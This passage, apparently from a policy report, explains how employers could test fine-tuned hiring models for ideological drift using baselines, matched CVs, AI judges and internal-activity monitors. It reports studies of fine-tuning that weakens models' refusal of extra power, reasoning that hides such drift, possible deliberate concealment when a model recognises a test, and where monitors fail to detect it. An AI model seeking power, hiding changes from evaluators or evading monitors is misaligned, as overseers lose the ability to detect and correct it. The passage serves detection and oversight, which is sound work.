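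That ignorance is the main argument for putting the duty on deploying firms. A vendor that measured a shift of 0.15 could not tell whether it was drift or the house view the customer wanted. Blocking such models would mean policing customers' opinions, though reporting the shift to the customer would avoid most of that problem. The deploying firm knows which changes it wanted and how it uses the model. It also has the applicants' records, so only the firm can check whether a shift in the model's answers on policing is matched by any change in its interviews. The firm can also address the drift by changing the training examples or returning to the vendor's model. For open-weight models trained in-house, the duty can only fall on the firm, because the model's publisher never learns that the training took place.

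But a duty on deploying firms alone would fail in the tool-vendor scenario. Hundreds of employers would each have to test for a change they can't measure, without being able to inspect the model, and a small employer may have nobody who knows how to run the test.

The most workable rule would require whoever orders the fine-tuning to compare the model before and after, since they have both versions and know what they wanted to change. They would give the results to anyone who buys the tool. The model vendor would supply a standard set of questions and keep the original model available for as long as customers use models derived from it. The deploying firm would check the decisions. Our employer would both compare the models and check the decisions if it fine-tuned the model itself, but would only check the decisions if it bought a screener.

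No American or European rule divides the work in quite this way, though Colorado's update notices and the EU's duty to cooperate each include part of this division. Such a rule would also have to address firms' incentive not to measure drift, because measuring it creates evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer may later request. California's employment rules partly offset that incentive, because testing can also count in the employer's favour.

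## What kind of test would detect it?

A before-and-after comparison would detect most kinds of ideological drift. The firm gives the same questions and the same CVs to the vendor model and the customised model, then checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers have tried most parts of this test, but nobody appears to have published the whole test on an employer's own model. For the employer in the running example, the computing would probably cost a few hundred dollars, but deciding what to ask would be harder.

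### Before training: a baseline and a scope

Before it trains anything, our employer should record the vendor model's exact version, settings and prompt instructions, run the whole test on that model, and save every answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, advises firms to keep all replies so that they can apply a better scoring method later. Once a vendor retires a closed model, the saved answers are the only baseline left. The employer can't ask a retired model new questions, so it should ask more at the start than it expects to need. With an open-weight model, it can simply keep a copy of the original weights.

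A common objection to political testing is that no neutral model exists to serve as a baseline. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it. Vendor models are poor candidates for a neutral baseline, since users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular ones, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors.

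The objection is a good one against a test that certifies models as neutral, but measuring a change doesn't require a neutral point. HR training moved GPT-4.1 from about 0.58 to 0.73 on the judge's scale, a shift of about 0.15 wherever one places the centre. The comparison can't show whether the vendor model's positions were acceptable or whether the new ones are better.

Firms may also want their model to have a viewpoint, so the test needs a declared scope. Before training, our employer could sort subjects into three lists:

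- **Meant to change:** pay equity, flexible working, handling of complaints.
- **Might change:** gender identity outside work, employment law.
- **Should not change:** criminal justice, taxation, the environment, gun policy, religion.

A shift on the first list shows that the training worked, and a shift on the third is drift. For the second list, the employer must decide in advance how much spillover it will accept. A careless firm could put every subject on the first list, which would make the test of opinions useless. Doing the same with the CVs would be harder, because the firm would have to state in writing that it wants gun-rights volunteers marked down.

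### Asking both models the same questions

The employer then asks both models about each subject. Kaplan used thirty questions per topic, each in six wordings, because a model's answer can depend on the phrasing. The employer could do the same for ten subjects on its third list, and add one set of HR questions and one set of control questions on topics such as hobbies. The control questions would reveal a general change of tone.

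The test should report each subject separately. In Kaplan's pilot, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed the combined score for seven kinds of behaviour by only 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the score for one of the seven, turning down chances to gain more power or resources than a task needs, fell by about 18 points. The employer should also record how much the answers vary, because a model can become erratic without its average score changing.

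To find out how much movement is ordinary, the employer asks each model everything twice. The true difference between two rounds with the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan calls this a null test. In his experiments, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points. The smallest shift that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error

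where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured shift. With thirty questions, Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points in the behaviour described above, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions. An employer that finds nothing should therefore report something like "no shift larger than 5 points", not "no drift".

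These figures come from two open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan tested dispositions such as accepting human oversight, not political views. The employer could use the same method to test political views, but it would have to measure the precision of its own questions.

Two more training runs would help to explain a shift. A second run on the same fifty answers would show how much the result depends on chance in training. A run on fifty bland answers, about payroll dates and booking leave, would show what fine-tuning does without the slant. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points, so even good data can have side effects. The employer would still compare the customised model with the vendor model to determine whether drift has occurred, and use the bland version to help find the cause.

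### A judge with its own politics

If an AI model judges the answers, its own leanings could distort the result. Kaplan argues that they mostly cancel out because the same judge scores both models. For example, if the judge places every answer 0.08 too far left and scores the vendor model at 0.66 and the customised model at 0.81, the shift is still 0.15. By the same reasoning, the judge need not be more capable than the model it scores.

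The argument holds only if the judge makes the same error before and after training, but fine-tuning can change the model's style and, with it, the judge's error. This may have inflated the HR result for GPT-4.1, because the judge counted systemic explanations as left-leaning. A forced choice between two written answers is less prone to this problem. The employer could also have people with different politics read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

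Asking more questions would reduce noise more than using a better judge. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. But a consistent judge can still have a bias that affects one model's style more than the other's.

A fixed list of questions also misses drift on any subject left off it. The employer can reduce this risk by adding new subjects in each round and using questions that staff have asked the assistant. If the employer can still run the vendor model, it can put the new questions to both that model and the customised one.

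### Why the Political Compass is weak evidence

It would be easier to give both models a ready-made questionnaire. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements with four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An unpublished formula turns the responses into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

To find out what changes those scores, Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open-weight models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and ran nearly 2,700 tests using ten wordings of the instructions. The wording alone significantly affected the scores, although asking someone to "choose an option" instead of "state your opinion" shouldn't change their politics. Fine-tuning also changed between 27% (Falcon) and 60% (Mistral) of individual answers.

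Political training data did not consistently change more answers than neutral data. Llama 3 changed 51% of its answers after training on general conversations and 42% after training on political ones. The direction of the changes also differed, with 72% going right after general conversations and 74% going left after political ones. The team found no such pattern that held for every model.

Given these results, a changed score on any value test, including our employer's, may reflect a new habit in answering multiple-choice questions rather than a new position. Using the same set of wordings for both models deals with the effects of wording, and the bland training run helps with changes in answering habits. Even so, the employer should have more confidence in a shift that appears in written answers, forced choices and CV decisions than in a shift on one questionnaire.

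Questionnaires can also confuse a model's leaning with its willingness to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out that most of these tests force a response and so hide refusals. They instead have the model respond to 105 statements in its own words, and another model sorts each answer into a level of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They then estimate separately how often the model avoids a question and which way it leans when it does answer. They found that unmodified models often avoided political questions and concluded that earlier research had overstated such models' partisanship, though they tested only GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model.

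If the vendor model declines 60 of 100 questions and the customised model declines only 20 after fine-tuning, the employer has 40 new opinions to examine. Staff would notice that change, but it is different from a reversal of opinions the model already expressed.

### Matched CVs

To find out whether the model's treatment of applicants has changed too, the employer needs matched CVs that differ only in a viewpoint cue. One copy might name the applicant as treasurer of a gun-rights group and the other as treasurer of a gun-control group, so that both show equal experience. A third copy that mentions a chess club would show whether the model favours one cause or penalises the other.

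Each copy goes through both models. For each model, the employer calculates

gap = share of gun-rights copies selected − share of gun-control copies selected

and subtracts the vendor model's gap from the customised model's. If the vendor model already favoured one side by 4 points and the customised model favours it by 9, fine-tuning has added 5. The original 4 points aren't drift, but they could still be unlawful where the law protects political beliefs.

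How many CVs does this take? Suppose the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change at the 5% significance level. Assume that the model gives each CV a yes or no, that the two copies get different decisions in 10% of pairs under each model, and that these differences are independent between CVs and between models. The number of CVs is then

(2.8 ÷ 0.05)² × (0.10 + 0.10) ≈ 627

With two copies and two models, that means about 2,500 decisions. Detecting a 10-point change takes only about 160 CVs, but a 2.5-point change takes about 2,500 CVs. If the copies get different decisions in 20% of pairs, all these numbers double, so the employer should run a small pilot first. Matching saves a lot of work, because with unmatched CVs and a 30% selection rate, the employer would need about 2,600 CVs in each of four groups to detect the same 5-point change.

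Severe drift is much easier to find. In the earlier hiring example, the drifted model rejected every applicant with a certain cue, but the impact ratio stayed at 0.95. Under the same assumption about the vendor model, a test with roughly twenty matched CVs would probably detect that change.

The employer should mostly use CVs near the cut-off, because drift mainly matters in close calls. The measured gap will then be larger than the gap for all applicants, and the employer should say so when it reports the figure. If the model ranks people in batches, each copy should take the same place in an otherwise identical batch, because models can favour whoever comes first.

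Testing many cues produces false alarms. With ten independent pairs of cues and no real drift, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The employer should therefore repeat any positive result with fresh CVs before acting on it.

### When the model reasons or recognises a test

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its score for declining extra power and resources was only 1 point below that of a version trained entirely on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, were enough to hide most of the change.

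Nobody knows whether reasoning hides political drift in the same way. But if a firm tests its model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, it may be using a model whose behaviour it has never tested. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for looking like a test. The questions that looked most like a test did not show more or less drift than the others, which is reassuring about accidental drift, but a model could still hide a change on purpose. Matched CVs are harder to recognise as a test because they can look exactly like ordinary work, especially if the employer mixes them into a normal batch.

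### What the vendors already measure

Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

1. dismissing the user's view
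2. amplifying the user's view
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering only one side
5. refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a single score is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. OpenAI does not report how often its AI judge agreed with human raters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to this evaluation and gives no newer results.

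Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might be for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, and separately records refusals and mentions of opposing views. In November 2025, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%.

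More recent Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed much like earlier models in its tests of bias and integrity.

The Claude judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The two judges differed most in their ratings of Llama 4. Agreement between models doesn't prove that either is right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

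Neither company's published scores cover our employer's customised model. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses in its own chat product, and tells business customers they may configure Claude to reflect their own values. But Anthropic has published its prompts and judging instructions, so our employer could use them to test its model before and after fine-tuning.

The before-and-after comparison would be fairly precise. If each of the 1,350 pairs were an independent pass or fail, the employer could detect a drop of about 2.4 percentage points from 95%. If all the pairs on a topic passed or failed together, the effective sample would be only 150 topics, and the smallest detectable drop would be about 7 points. The evaluation also covers mainly US politics and single replies. It measures whether a model helps both sides equally, not whether its own positions have moved or how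 it ranks accountants.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which could reveal a change that the test questions miss. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They instruct a model to show a trait and then to do the opposite, and use the average difference in internal activity as the direction for that trait. Every ten training steps, they give the model 115 ordinary prompts and measure how far its activity has moved along each direction. A statistical model then predicts how often the model will give misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%.

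The team tested this on 468 snapshots of models during training. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. A monitor that used only training loss, the usual measure of progress in training, missed 47%.

Those error rates apply only to conditions close to those in which the team calibrated the monitor. When the team applied it to a larger Qwen model without recalibration, it missed every dangerous snapshot, and recalibration reduced the misses to 16%. The calibration used twelve training runs for each model. None of the seven traits is political, and when the team replaced them with qualities such as formality and humour, the monitor missed 37% of the dangerous snapshots. A political version would therefore need its own directions and training runs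 with known drift.

Internal measurements can also change in response to harmless training. Kaplan, using the same team's code, found that training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as the harmful content then added did. An alarm is a good reason to test the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that anything undesirable has happened.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) offers a simpler method that needs no labelled examples of harm. It runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, takes the difference in internal activity, and filters out the parts that mostly reflect writing style. The remaining difference is the fine-tuned model's score. Parekh rates how well these scores separate contaminated models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For a small Qwen model, the method achieved 1.0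 even when only 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice. Tests of the model's output showed no sign of contamination until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

CANARY would probably miss our employer's drift, because it tests for harmful content. When Parekh trained the model to adopt a benign legal persona, CANARY scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. A model that has started to write like an HR consultant has changed in much the same way. CANARY was also weaker with a small form of low-rank adaptation (0.82 to 0.86), and firms commonly use low-rank adaptation to fine-tune.

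Both tools require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have. A vendor that hosts fine-tuning could use them to decide which customised models to examine more closely. Questions and matched CVs are more practical for our employer and closer to what it needs to know.

### Repeating the test

The employer should run the test again after every round of fine-tuning, before using the new version on applicants. It should also repeat the test when the vendor updates its model, which can happen without a change of name.

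The employer needs a new baseline after a vendor update. Suppose the old vendor model scored 0.58 on policing and its fine-tuned version scored 0.73, while the new vendor model scores 0.66 and its fine-tuned version scores 0.70. Staff would see little change, from 0.73 to 0.70. But drift from fine-tuning has fallen from 0.15 to 0.04, and the vendor's update has raised the starting point by 0.08. Without both baselines, the employer couldn't separate the effect of the vendor's update from the effect of fine-tuning.

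Where possible, the test should run both versions of the model at the same time on the same service. Kaplan's scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so comparing new answers with saved ones adds some uncertainty.

### Which rules could require it, and what it would cost

Several existing duties could include this test without a new system of audits.

| Existing duty | Change needed |
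|---|---|
| California privacy rules: update the risk assessment after a material change | Require a comparison with the version before the change |
| EU AI Act: test a high-risk system against metrics chosen in advance | List value tests and matched CVs among the expected metrics |
| Bank guidance: validate models and evaluate changes to vendor products | Extend it to generative AI |
| Federal purchases under M-26-04: agencies may request bias tests and details of fine-tuning | Require both for customised models, with results for the version the agency receives |
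| New York City's hiring audit | Add a trigger for retraining, a saved baseline and matched CVs |

The federal purchasing rule would need the least change, because an agency can already request both items. New York's rule would need the most, because its audit has no baseline and is triggered only by the passage of a year.

The computing is cheap, at about $250 if a million tokens cost $15. Asking two models twelve sets of thirty questions, in six wordings, twice each, produces 8,640 answers. Assuming 500 tokens for each question and answer, 1,000 for judging it, and 1,500 for each of the 2,520 CV decisions, the total is about 17 million tokens. Each further pair of viewpoint cues adds about $57. If the model ranks CVs in batches of twenty, each pair costs about $1,100 instead.

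Wachter and colleagues also used few resources, collecting about 66,000 answers with roughly 40 hours of processing on specialised chips and less than $10 of paid access to GPT models.

Staff time would cost more, because someone has to agree the scope, write or adapt 360 questions, prepare the CVs and investigate any shift. This might take two or three weeks the first time and a few days after each retraining. A small employer could avoid much of this work if vendors or regulators published a standard set of questions and CVs, but it would still have to decide which of its model's opinions it meant to change.
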